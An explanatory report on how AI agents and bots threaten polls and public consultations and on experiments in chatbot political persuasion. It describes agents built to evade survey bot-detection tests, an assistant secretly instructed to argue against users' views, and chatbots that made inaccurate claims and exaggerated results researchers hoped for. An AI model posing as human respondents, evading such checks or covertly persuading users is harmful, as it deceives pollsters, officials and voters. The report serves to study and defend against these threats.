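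Prolific funded a larger audit, which Gordon led. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific's detection tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies and about 16% of 400 responses from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. In an earlier trial, the tool flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI agents and none of the 124 completed by people. But the audit used only participants with high approval ratings, and Westwood points out that outsiders cannot test the tool because Prolific has not released it.

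The best evidence on detecting AI agents comes from a university team's paper, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026). The team tried 12 tests on several kinds of AI agent and on 211 people whom they watched take the survey in person. Five tests flagged many of the agents and almost none of the people. These included an analysis of typing, instructions in transparent text that only software would read, and a harder version of the questions that AI may answer better than a person could. Ordinary attention checks were not among the five, which supports Westwood's claim that such checks no longer work.

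The researchers then ran the survey on seven platforms. The share of respondents who failed at least one of the five tests was 6.0% on Prolific, 8.6% on Verasight, between 10% and 20% on four others, and 41% on Mechanical Turk, compared with 2.4% among people tested in person. If people online also failed at a rate of 2.4%, and every agent failed, agents would make up about 4% of respondents on Prolific and about 40% on Mechanical Turk. These estimates are rough because most of the samples had only 100 to 200 respondents and some people online may have failed by pasting text or looking up answers.

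Both audits found far more suspected AI on Mechanical Turk, which stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026, than on any other platform. Their results for the other platforms differ more, perhaps because they used different tests and Gordon selected trusted participants. Gordon told Retraction Watch that the flagged responses were poor and probably came from old-fashioned scripted bots, since real chatbots did better than people on nearly every measure.

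Neither audit can rule out injection. Sixteen fake respondents would make up 1% of a poll of 1,600, which is less than the 2.4% of genuine people who failed Zhang and colleagues' tests. A platform could therefore have the same failure rate as a group of verified humans and still contain enough agents to reverse a 1-point lead.

Zhang and colleagues also invited experts to build agents that could beat the survey. Six agents whose designers knew nothing about the tests always failed. The designer of a seventh agent knew all the tests and could practise on them. This agent, built with Anthropic's Claude Code, eventually passed every test it attempted, but the designer left out one that would have meant breaking web browsers' terms of use. The agent averaged 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for people, and cost $6.23 to run for a reward of $1.

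The researchers conclude that nobody could make money with such an agent. That should deter people who cheat for rewards, but it is less likely to deter someone trying to change a poll's result. Running the agent 52 times, enough to reverse the largest lead in Westwood's seven polls, would cost $324. The attacker would have more difficulty learning the tests in advance and getting 52 accounts into the sample. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise researchers to keep changing their tests.

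Checking only the text of answers may do little to detect AI agents. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) compared AI answers with human ones from three real surveys. Existing detectors easily caught simple uses of AI, but did little better than guessing when an agent kept up a consistent persona throughout. The agents still left traces in their behaviour, and a method that combined several of these did better than any existing detector. Wang and colleagues warn that an attacker could remove each trace with a suitable prompt.

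The most visible attacks so far have been clumsy. In September 2025, podiatry researchers opened an online survey, expecting about 60 responses. They received 32 in the first three weeks and 2,334 in the fourth, most of which they suspected came from AI, according to *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research*. A surge that large is easy to notice, so a patient attacker who wanted to influence a poll would send far fewer responses.

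### Three ways to remove bogus respondents

Pollsters had trouble with bogus respondents well before AI agents could take surveys. A widely publicised 2024 survey that appeared to show church attendance rising in Britain was later withdrawn. In *Fraudulent Data Influencing Decision-Making*, Meneses treats the withdrawal as a warning about bogus respondents, organised "survey farms" and people who use AI to answer paid surveys.

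In August 2026 Mercer reported how well three methods removed such respondents from Pew's opt-in survey of 11,114 adults. The first was the set of trap questions about a fictitious social network and other impossible things. The second was a commercial prescreening service, which asks a few questions before the survey starts and checks each person's device and location. For the third, Pew asked respondents for their name and address and kept only those it could find in a commercial voter file, a database of nearly all registered American voters.

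Nobody knew which respondents were bogus, so Mercer looked for typical signs. One was answering yes to 10 or more of 15 yes/no questions, which few honest people would do because many of the questions were about uncommon things. Careless respondents also tend to choose answers near the top of a list, so Pew varied the order of the answers and measured how much more often people chose an answer when it came first.

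| | No screening | Trap questions | Prescreening | Voter-file matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents removed | none | 18% | 48% | 64% |
| Said yes to 10 or more of 15 questions | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| Average gain from appearing first | 7 points | 3 points | 4 points | 9 points |
| Harris's lead over Trump in 2024 | tied | 3 points | 6 points | 7 points |

Voter-file matching made the data worse because it removed mostly honest people and kept many bad answers. About half of the respondents declined to give their name and address, and only 3% of those who declined said yes to 10 or more questions, compared with 12% of those who agreed. Honest respondents may have good reason to keep their address private, while cheats will give whatever the survey asks for. Some bogus respondents gave details that matched a real voter, possibly someone other than themselves.

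All three methods also made the presidential result less accurate. Trump had won by about 2 points, and the unscreened sample showed a tie. Bogus respondents disproportionately said they had voted for Trump, which had hidden that the genuine respondents leaned too far towards Harris. Mercer doubts that bogus respondents favour one party. In an earlier Pew study of opt-in samples, respondents who said yes to almost everything claimed by large margins to have voted for Joe Biden in 2020, so many of them may name whoever won.

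Pew collected these data between 14 and 19 November 2024, almost a year before Westwood published his study. Only about 1% of the answers to an open-ended question looked AI-generated, and those were easy to spot. The test is therefore weak evidence of how well the three methods would work against capable agents. Trap questions worked well against careless people, but Westwood's agent never fell for such questions. Matching names to records might work better against agents than it did against people, if the attacker could not use other people's details.

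Some researchers still think people are the larger problem. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, Litman blames humans for most of the bad data online. But Litman's studies date from 2018 to 2023, when an agent like Westwood's would have been very hard to build.

### Why random samples of addresses are harder to enter

Polls that recruit by post from a random list of addresses are largely protected from fake respondents, since nobody can sign up for them. Reversing a 1-point lead among the 3,554 respondents to Pew's July 2026 survey would take 36 fakes. An attacker could do that in an opt-in poll of the same size by getting 36 accounts into the sample, but in Pew's survey would need accomplices in the randomly selected homes.

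The low response rate makes this somewhat easier. At a response rate of 3%, Pew would have to approach about 118,000 people, or roughly one in every 2,200 adults, to get 3,554 respondents. If every accomplice accepted the invitation and stayed on the panel, the attacker would need about 79,000 of them across the country to expect 36 in the survey. If accomplices responded at the same 3% rate as everyone else, the attacker would need about 2.6 million. In either case, an attacker could use that many supporters more effectively in other ways.

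A genuine panel member could still let a chatbot answer, but each member has only one account, so one dishonest person adds only one bad answer. An attacker might do better by breaking into the pollster's computers or bribing someone who handles the data, and random sampling doesn't protect against either.

This protection is expensive. Pew Research Center has to post letters, persuade reluctant people to join, and offer phone interviews to those who do not want to answer online. Paying 600 panel members about $11 each for a survey would cost about $6,600 before any other expenses, whereas FiftyPlusOne bought 600 complete opt-in interviews in Mississippi for $900. A local newspaper covering a primary usually cannot afford a panel survey, though a national research centre can pay for several a year.

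Westwood recommends random samples of addresses, or panels that vet their members thoroughly, for research that needs reliable data. If all pollsters followed that advice, there would be fewer polls. Each one would have more influence on polling averages, and attackers would have more reason to try to infiltrate it.

### Errors without an attacker

AI agents can distort a survey even if nobody tells them which way to answer. Zhang and colleagues asked survey respondents how ethical it was to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk, compared with 0.86 among people they tested in person. After they removed everyone who failed a test designed to detect AI, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22 and no longer differed reliably from the in-person average.

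An agent may also give researchers the result they hope for. Westwood repeated a well-known experiment that asks some respondents whether they would support an American military strike on a democracy, and others whether they would support one on a non-democracy. In an earlier study with human participants, 41% supported attacking the democracy and 50% the non-democracy. Among the agents, the figures were 23% and 57%. The agents guessed the purpose of the study in more than 84% of trials, and their answers greatly exaggerated the effect being tested.

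Some companies have stopped interviewing people and instead use a language model to predict the public's answers, which is called silicon sampling. Pew tested it using digital twins, simulated respondents that each stand for a particular person. Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, reports that the results reflected public opinion poorly, especially for Republicans and Black adults. A companion chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports that the simulated respondents also exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look almost universal.

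An extreme example shows how both errors can arise. Suppose 55% of one group and 45% of another support a policy. A model that gives every simulated person the most common answer in their group will report 100% support in the first group and none in the second. If the groups are the same size, the overall figure may still be about right, so a pollster who checks only the total will not notice the errors. Anyone who reads the results by group will see far more division between them than exists.

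Pollsters may still struggle to spot an injected agent despite these weaknesses. The agent has to resemble only one plausible person, whereas a silicon sample has to represent everyone, including people with unusual combinations of views. A few dozen agents among 1,600 real respondents would leave a pattern too faint for most pollsters to find.

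## Automated responses to government consultations

In a public consultation, a government publishes a proposal and invites anyone to comment before a deadline, usually through an online form. Respondents do not have to join a panel first, and any number can reply. In late 2023, a UK consultation on smoking and vaping drew 118,756 responses in eight weeks. The health department concluded that bots had sent 90,835 of them.

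### The UK vaping consultation

The UK government wanted to ban the sale of tobacco to anyone born in 2009 or later and to make vaping less attractive to children, partly by restricting disposable vapes. Its *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) reports that 79.6% of the respondents it accepted as genuine supported restrictions on disposables and 18% opposed them.

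Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore, public health researchers at the universities of Edinburgh and Bath, later obtained more details through a freedom of information request and published their findings in the journal *Tobacco Control* in October 2026. Over 99.9% of the bot responses opposed the restrictions. According to *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), an account of the study by the news site Bot Mutiny, 81.3% of respondents would have appeared to oppose the restrictions if the department had counted every response.

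A much smaller attack could have changed the result. Supporters of restrictions led opponents by 61.6 percentage points among the 27,921 genuine responses, or about 17,200 people. That many fake responses opposing restrictions would have produced a tie, and the bots sent more than five times that number.

The bots were also easy to recognise. The department found large numbers of duplicates, arriving in quick succession from a few internet addresses. The data did not fit the path the form took people through. The bots left all 27 of the form's text boxes blank. The consultation had 71 questions, according to *The UK Tobacco and Vapes Bill (2023/4)*, a study of the industry's arguments, but 90,833 of the bots answered only three. The same number gave social media as the place they had heard about the consultation.

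Maani and Gilmore could not check the department's classification because the department released only the content of the responses, without the technical data. It had refused their first request because of the cost and a second under legal exemptions. The responses were so uniform that few are likely to have come from real people filling in the form. It is harder to know how many bots the department missed. If a program filled in the form at human speed, from many addresses, its responses could be among the 27,921 that the department accepted.

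Nobody has identified the sender. Maani and Gilmore suspect a coordinated campaign and note that the tobacco industry has organised mass responses before. But among respondents who declared links to that industry, 64% supported restrictions on disposable vapes. Sellers of disposables had a more obvious motive, and the form had no question about links to the vaping industry. One person with a strong opinion and some programming skill could also have sent the responses.

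### Were they AI bots?

The Guardian called the episode an attempt to use AI to derail health policy, and *Most responses to smoking bill consultation ‘generated by AI bots’* (Bowthorpe, 2026) also attributed the responses to AI. The researchers did not attribute them to AI, and the University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) refers only to bots and automated interference.

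The evidence does not support the AI label. The responses contained no text for a language model to write, and a short script that repeatedly submitted the same three answers could have produced them all. Programmers could write such a script long before ChatGPT. The sender might have asked a chatbot to write the script, but nothing the department released suggests this.

The department's spokesperson said that its controls had worked, and the ban on disposable vapes went ahead. The controls worked against a very simple program, but AI agents that can pass survey checks would be much harder to spot.

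### The 2017 net neutrality comments

An American consultation six years earlier attracted far more fake comments. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates internet providers, proposed to repeal its rules protecting net neutrality, the principle that providers should treat all traffic equally. It received more than 22 million comments. The New York Attorney General investigated and concluded that nearly 18 million were fake, as Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press.

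Broadband for America, a group whose members included AT&T and Comcast, ran a $4.2 million campaign for repeal that produced about 8.5 million of the fake responses, at roughly 50 cents each. It hired marketing firms to find supporters by offering gift cards and prize draw entries, but nearly all of the firms made up the responses, according to findings quoted by Common Dreams (2021).

The firms signed the comments with the names and addresses of real people without their consent. Hot Air's *NY Attorney General finds 82% of public comments on net neutrality* (2021) recounts that one firm copied the names and addresses it used from a data breach. A comment supporting repeal carried the name of Kenneth Langsam, a New York man who had been dead for seven years.

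The Attorney General found no evidence that the broadband companies or their lobbying firm knew about the fraud. The contractors they had paid to recruit supporters found it easier to fabricate them. Three of the contractors agreed to pay $4.4 million, according to Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*.

Many comments in favour of net neutrality were also fake. A 19-year-old computer science student in California submitted more than 7.7 million of them under made-up names. The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality* puts the total number of fakes on that side at 9.3 million, slightly more than the broadband campaign produced.

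The FCC repealed the rules that December. The fake comments probably did not decide the outcome, since those on the two sides nearly cancelled out and the agency had proposed the repeal itself. The Attorney General believed that many of the fakes gave the FCC "cover" for its decision.

In a 2021 post in Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier argued that investigators had detected this attack because it was fairly crude. He warned that AI was making it possible to produce convincing comments in huge numbers.

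### Comments written by AI and sent by people

In 2026 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, consulted the public on stricter tobacco rules and received more than 80,000 responses. Such consultations usually draw fewer than 1,000. Pointer and NOS, two Dutch news organisations, ran about 65,000 of the responses through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. Pangram classed 35% of them as AI-generated, according to *Philip Morris rejects press claims it ‘rigged’ the EU tobacco consultation* (Torbidoni, 2026). Among responses from the Netherlands, the figure was 71%.

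The journalists traced most of the AI-written responses to a tool from the tobacco company Philip Morris International. Smokers reached the tool through a QR code on posters in tobacco shops. They answered a few questions about what they smoked and which issues mattered to them, and the tool wrote a first-person comment for them to submit.

The tool steered its users towards the company's position. Only one of the eleven issues it offered them favoured stricter rules. In at least 50 cases it added arguments against regulation that the user had not selected, according to the National Committee Against Smoking's *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation* (2026). The committee campaigns against the tobacco industry, but it was summarising the journalists' findings.

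Philip Morris replied that users could edit the text and decide whether to send it. This reasonably answers the charge that the respondents were fake, since a real smoker who dislikes the proposed rules may welcome help with writing. Campaign groups have offered supporters ready-made letters for decades, but officials can see that a thousand identical letters come from one campaign. If software words each letter differently, officials may think that a thousand people reached the same view independently. The posters and the tool also mentioned the company only in small print.

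The Commission said it was concerned, but it was still revising the rules when the journalists published their findings, so the campaign could not yet have affected its decision. The Dutch advertising watchdog later reprimanded Philip Morris for breaking the ban on tobacco advertising, according to DutchNews' *Philip Morris rebuked over AI campaign against EU tobacco rules*.

In June 2025, the board of the Los Angeles area's air-quality agency voted 7 to 5 to reject fees meant to steer buyers away from gas furnaces and water heaters. The agency had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the plan through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI help with writing to officials. The agency's proposals normally attract fewer than half a dozen comments.

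Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the vote. GovTech ran the newspaper's story under the headline *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, which overstates the evidence, since the story says it is unclear how the campaign used AI. A federal prosecutor had also threatened to challenge the fees in court, and board members cited the cost to owners and the strain on the electricity grid, according to Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances*.

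Nobody knows how many of the emails were genuine. The agency contacted a small number of the supposed senders, and only five replied. Two confirmed their messages and three said they knew nothing about them. Even if those five were a random sample, the share of all supposed senders who knew nothing about their emails could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

### Why a consultation is easier to flood than a poll

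A consultation accepts everything that arrives before the deadline, so an attacker can keep adding fake responses to the total until then. In a poll, the pollster chooses whom to question and stops at a planned number of interviews, so most fake accounts on a survey panel never get into a given poll.

Officials do not know how many responses to expect, so a surge is weak evidence of fraud. An opinion piece in The Critic points out that 4.6 million people answered an EU consultation on daylight saving time in 2018. People reply in large numbers when a proposal affects their daily lives.

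Pollsters can turn away respondents who refuse to prove who they are. Governments have more reason to avoid this, since a consultation is supposed to be open to everyone affected. Azzurra Moores of the think tank Demos told the Guardian that every barrier to bots also makes it harder for real people to take part. Maani and Gilmore still recommend better screening, along with questions about conflicts of interest, although someone running a secret campaign would presumably answer those questions falsely.

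Even without fake responses, a consultation is a poor measure of public opinion. People aged 35 to 54 made up 48% of the individuals who answered the UK consultation but only 26% of the population, while those aged 75 or over made up 2% of respondents and 9% of the population. A pollster would weight the answers to correct for age, but could not correct for people with strong views being more likely to respond.

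### A false majority and an overloaded agency

Flooding a consultation can make an unpopular position look popular and overwhelm officials with material they have to read. American courts can overturn a regulation if the agency ignored a significant comment, so an agency takes a legal risk if it discards submissions just because they look suspicious.

The UK bots risked creating a false majority, but they left every text box empty and so gave officials nothing extra to read. The net neutrality comments risked both creating a false majority and overwhelming the officials who had to read them. At two minutes per comment, one official working full time would need more than 400 years to read all 22 million.

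Software can reduce how much officials have to read. The UK health department used a program to group individuals' comments by similar wording. At least two officials then reviewed the typical words in each group and a sample of quotations. Language models can now do much more of this work by reading every comment and listing each distinct argument.

AI may help agencies cope with the volume of comments, but it doesn't show how many people stand behind an argument. Agencies have relied on duplicated text to recognise organised campaigns, and a language model can word one argument in 20,000 different ways. If an agency's software then reports that 20,000 people raised the same concern, the campaign has created a false majority.

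### Arguments or votes

Some lawyers think the alarm about fake comments is exaggerated. *Fraudulent Malattributed Comments in Agency Rulemaking*, an article in the *Cardozo Law Review*, argues that people are alarmed because they misunderstand what these consultations are for. Agencies ask for comments to learn about facts and arguments they may have missed, so a million copies of a good argument should count for no more than one. The article still recommends that agencies try to keep fakes out.

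This reply holds when officials judge each argument on its merits and ignore how many people made it. For example, officials can check an engineer's calculation that a new rule would overload the grid, whoever sent it. Flooding can then waste an agency's time or hide a useful comment, but it cannot sway the decision by numbers alone.

However, officials often consider the numbers. The UK health department published percentages for its multiple-choice questions and described respondents as "strongly in favour" of banning disposable vapes. Elected members of a regional board may treat 20,000 emails as a warning about the next election. In both cases, the consultation works partly as a vote, but has no electoral roll or limit of one ballot per person.

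The reply is also weaker when a comment's value depends on who wrote it. Some respondents to the UK consultation said their health had improved after they switched from smoking to vaping. Such accounts are useful evidence if they are true, but a language model can invent thousands, each with different details. An official who ignores the totals and reads only for content could still be misled.

A government, or an AI company consulting on rules for its models, can avoid some of these problems by collecting arguments separately from measuring support. It can invite everyone to submit arguments and evidence, publish no percentages of comments for or against, and poll a random sample if it wants to know how many people agree. Fake comments could not then directly change the reported level of support, but officials would still have to check any personal stories they relied on.

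## Experiments in which chatbots changed voters' opinions

An attacker can change people's opinions as well as misrepresent them through fabricated polls, fake respondents and flooded consultations. Two large studies from December 2025 found that a few minutes of conversation with a chatbot shifted political opinions more than campaign advertising usually does. A field experiment in 2026 found a far smaller effect when people used a chatbot for their own purposes and it mentioned politics only in passing.

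### Chatbots arguing for a candidate

Before the 2024 US presidential election, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues asked 2,306 Americans to rate their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump from 0 to 100 (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, 2025). Each participant then exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for one of the candidates, and rated their preference again. The researchers assigned the chatbots at random, so the groups differed beforehand only by chance. They told the chatbots to be respectful, keep to the facts and fit their arguments to each participant's political preferences.

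The persuasion effect is the difference in opinion between people exposed to a message and a comparison group. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) put this effect at about 2 to 3 points in the American experiment, and the usual effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. David Rand, one of the experiment's researchers, told *Scientific American* that the chatbots' influence was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign ads.

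The chatbots had more success with opponents. Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot moved nearly 4 points towards her, as Petrova (2025), in *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*, reports, while Harris supporters moved about 1.5 points towards Trump. People who already favoured the chatbot's candidate became only slightly more favourable, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*

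The researchers ran similar experiments before the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland, where opponents of the chatbot's candidate moved by about 10 points. The effect also reached double digits on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. One likely reason for the smaller effect in the US presidential election is that Trump was running for the third time and most voters had already made up their minds about him.

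Roughly a third of the chatbots' effect on voters' opinions remained a month later. Conversations about policy changed more minds than conversations about personality, and chatbots that offered specific evidence were more persuasive than those that did not. But some of the evidence was false. Chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones, although both had instructions to be truthful.

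### Why points on a scale are not votes

The same average shift on a scale can result from different numbers of people switching sides. If 1,000 Trump supporters each move 4 points towards Harris, someone who goes from 20 to 24 still votes for Trump. Only those who started within 4 points of the middle switch, and if there are 20 of them, that is 2% of the group. The average would also rise by 4 points if 80 people went from 25 to 75 and nobody else moved, but then 8% would switch.

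More voters can also change sides than the average shift in opinion suggests. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a chatbot that argued openly against participants' views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. One conversation moved the average by 0.49 points on a five-point scale (about 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100), yet the share of people taking the chatbot's side on a payment of $1,500 a month rose by 21 percentage points. Few Americans have settled views on basic income, so many participants probably needed only a small change in opinion to switch sides. Voters choosing between two famous candidates, by contrast, have usually settled on one already.

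### Bigger models, better training and more facts

The other study from December 2025, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), examined what makes a chatbot persuasive. In it, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

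In the British study, talking to GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found no clear advantage for interactive messages, but the British study was much larger. Both studies found little benefit from tailoring arguments to the individual.

The British researchers also estimated how much computing power had gone into training each model. Every tenfold increase added about 1.6 points to the persuasion effect:

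gain in points = 1.59 × log₁₀(new computing power ÷ old computing power)

A model with 100 times the computing power should therefore gain about 3.2 points. This relationship was clear among models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way, but not among models that commercial developers had trained with their own methods. For those, the estimate was 0.3 points per tenfold increase, with a plausible range of −1.2 to 1.9.

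This later stage, called post-training, turns a model that predicts text into an assistant, and it made a large difference to persuasiveness. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were probably the same size. Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, used roughly 12 times as much computing power as GPT-4o but was less persuasive than the newer GPT-4o (9.1 points against 11.8).

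| Change | Gain in persuasion effect |
|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power | 1.6 points |
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o | 3.5 points |
| Choosing replies for persuasiveness, open models | 2.3 points |
| Choosing replies for persuasiveness, commercial models | 0.6 points |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 points |
| Tailoring arguments to the individual | 0.4 points |

The researchers trained a second model, called a reward model, on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far each reply would move a person's opinion. At every turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one the reward model predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B from about 6 points to 9, which matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Llama-3.1-8B is free and small enough to run on a laptop, so an attacker with a modest budget could do the same.

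Most of the successful methods increased the number of factual claims the model made. Asking a model to use facts worked better than asking it to tell stories or appeal to people's moral values. Across the instructions, each additional claim per conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

Accuracy fell as the number of claims rose. Fact-checking software, which the researchers tested against professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of all claims as accurate. It rated 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims as accurate when the model had instructions to use facts, and 78% when it had other instructions. Choosing replies for persuasiveness also lowered the accuracy of the open models, by about 2 percentage points. The reward model scored replies only by their expected effect on opinion, so the procedure did not favour true claims over false ones.

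The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A chatbot that packs many claims into a short conversation probably makes more mistakes because it runs out of good evidence.

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot with the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. They estimated that about 30% of the chatbot's claims would be inaccurate.

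### Newer models in 2026

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven newer models on two American issues, with 19,145 participants. One issue was whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. A campaign video raised support by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3 on average. An earlier experiment that Chen and Kalla also worked on had found no clear difference between the effects of campaign ads and Claude 3.5, an older Anthropic model.

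Chen and colleagues attribute the improvement to the models' greater general ability. Their rankings suggest that training also matters. Claude models were the most persuasive overall and Grok 4 was the least, even though xAI had reported that Grok 4 scored about twice as high as OpenAI's o3 on a difficult test of expert knowledge. The chatbots had an advantage in the comparison with advertising, because each video lasted at most a minute, while a typical conversation included more than 600 words from the chatbot.

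The advice to use facts no longer worked for every model. It helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 but cut GPT-5's effect from 20 percentage points to 11. Without this advice, GPT-5 often urged people to act, for example by calling their representative, and opinions changed more in conversations with more of these appeals. This correlation doesn't show that the appeals changed opinions, since a chatbot may make them mainly to people who already seem to agree.

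In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a British team (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then tested AI against elite debaters and professional canvassers. The 56 debaters, including four world champions, picked the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. The AI models still moved opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and they beat the canvassers by 5.9 points. None of the 275 people who competed in the first two studies did better than the AI average.

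The debaters improved slightly after studying the AI's methods, but the gap closed only when the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length. Before that, a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. Under the limits, the AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and tied with the coached debaters. If the advantage comes mainly from volume, people's reading speed limits it, though a better model might still choose its claims more skilfully.

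The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether participants thought their conversation partner had lied.

In the first two studies, the AI models moved opinion by an average of 13.9 points. This is between the 11.8 points for GPT-4o and the 15.9 points estimated for the best combination in 2025. The comparison is rough because the issues were different, but it shows no sudden jump. Neither 2026 study gave models of different sizes the same post-training, so neither can show whether persuasiveness kept rising with computing power, as it did in the 2025 results, or levelled off. But their results support the earlier finding that training and instructions can matter more than size.

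### From one conversation to an election margin

The effect of a chatbot campaign on a two-candidate race depends on three quantities. Let e be the share of contacted voters who switch to the campaign's candidate, r the share of all voters it contacts, and k the share of the effect that remains on election day. Then

change in margin = 2 × e × r × k

The 2 is there because each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other.

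Suppose a campaign's chatbot talks to 10% of voters a month before the election, and 3% of them switch to its candidate. If a third of the effect lasts, the margin changes by 2 × 3 × 0.1 × ⅓ = 0.2 percentage points, or 2,000 votes in an election with a million voters. The 3% comes from treating points on Lin and colleagues' scale as votes, which could overstate or understate the effect.

| Example | Voters who switch | Voters reached | Effect remaining | Change in margin |
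|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign chatbot, a month before | 3% | 10% | one third | 0.2 points |
| Campaign chatbot, the day before | 3% | 10% | all | 0.6 points |
| Popular assistant with a hidden bias | 1% | 40% | all | 0.8 points |

The change in the second and third examples is larger than Crowley's half-point win in the Wisconsin primary. The third example uses the 1-point effect that Velez and colleagues measured for a chatbot with hidden instructions. It has the smallest effect per person, but the largest total effect because so many people use the assistant. It is also the least certain, since the true effect could be zero and nobody has measured it for a choice between candidates.

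### Paid listeners and ordinary users

Most of these experiments paid people to have a political conversation. In Lin and colleagues' study, participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). People outside an experiment can ignore a chatbot, and most of them rarely discuss politics with one.

Velez and colleagues built a general-purpose assistant, which 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota used for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, the assistant had secret instructions to argue against some participants' views on basic income whenever the subject fit naturally into a conversation. The others used an unmodified assistant, and at the end some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

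The open conversation moved the share of people taking the chatbot's side by 21 percentage points, while eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved it by 1 point, with a margin of error of about 2.7 points. On a more precise three-question scale, hidden persuasion probably had a small effect, about a tenth of the open conversation's.

The biased assistant had few opportunities to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the people using it had seen it do so. The researchers added economic news and topic suggestions to the home page, and the figure rose to 60%. Even then, the assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations.

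Velez and colleagues estimated that the mentions also had little effect on people who saw them, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A typical hidden attempt included 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Some participants noticed the bias. Those with the biased assistant rated it as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it or recommend it, so a company that tried this could lose customers.

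Chatbots seem to have even fewer chances to change people's opinions about elections than about economic policy. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterms. About 0.5% of the conversations were about elections or voting, and in about 0.01% the user asked for a voting recommendation.

A company might be able to change voters' opinions more than this experiment did. Participants knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasion, which may have made them wary. The researchers also changed only the assistant's instructions, whereas a developer could train a model to persuade and could control its web search results.

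### Fading effects and rival campaigns

In the longest follow-up so far, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the contest with debaters and canvassers again 5 to 10 months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. An AI campaign that ended in spring would therefore have lost most of its effect by November, though slightly more would remain than after a campaign by people.

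If two rival campaigns use equally persuasive chatbots on the same number of each other's supporters, the votes they win from each other cancel out. But one campaign's chatbot may be more persuasive. In Chen and colleagues' second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved 26% of opponents towards the more liberal position and 12% towards the more conservative one. The two groups of participants held different views to begin with, so the gap may reflect the people more than the model. A developer could also create a gap deliberately by deciding which positions its models will argue for.

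### Campaign chatbots in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns can use chatbots to start political conversations with voters by text. Ace Parsi, a Democratic congressional candidate in West Virginia, did this even though he described himself as "personally pretty against AI". CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that a growing number of campaigns did the same. The software uses campaign-approved material, can hold thousands of conversations a day, and records what voters care about. Some campaigns also used it to try to change voters' minds.

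Chatbots remove much of the work of talking to voters. Conversations in the contest with debaters typically lasted 14 minutes. One canvasser would need about 12 years of full-time work to hold 100,000 conversations of that length, while software that held 5,000 a day would finish in 20 days.

Getting replies is harder. If one person in 20 answered and stayed for a full conversation, the campaign would have to text 2 million people, twice the number of voters in the example above, to have 100,000 conversations. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports that some in the texting industry expect AI to revolutionise campaigning, while others say that political texts are limited and annoying and that AI will not improve them.

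Text messages are also too short for the long, fact-filled replies that worked best in experiments. But the AI limited to human length and speed did as well as coached champion debaters. A campaign using such software loses the advantage of volume but could still give every voter who replies a very skilled correspondent.

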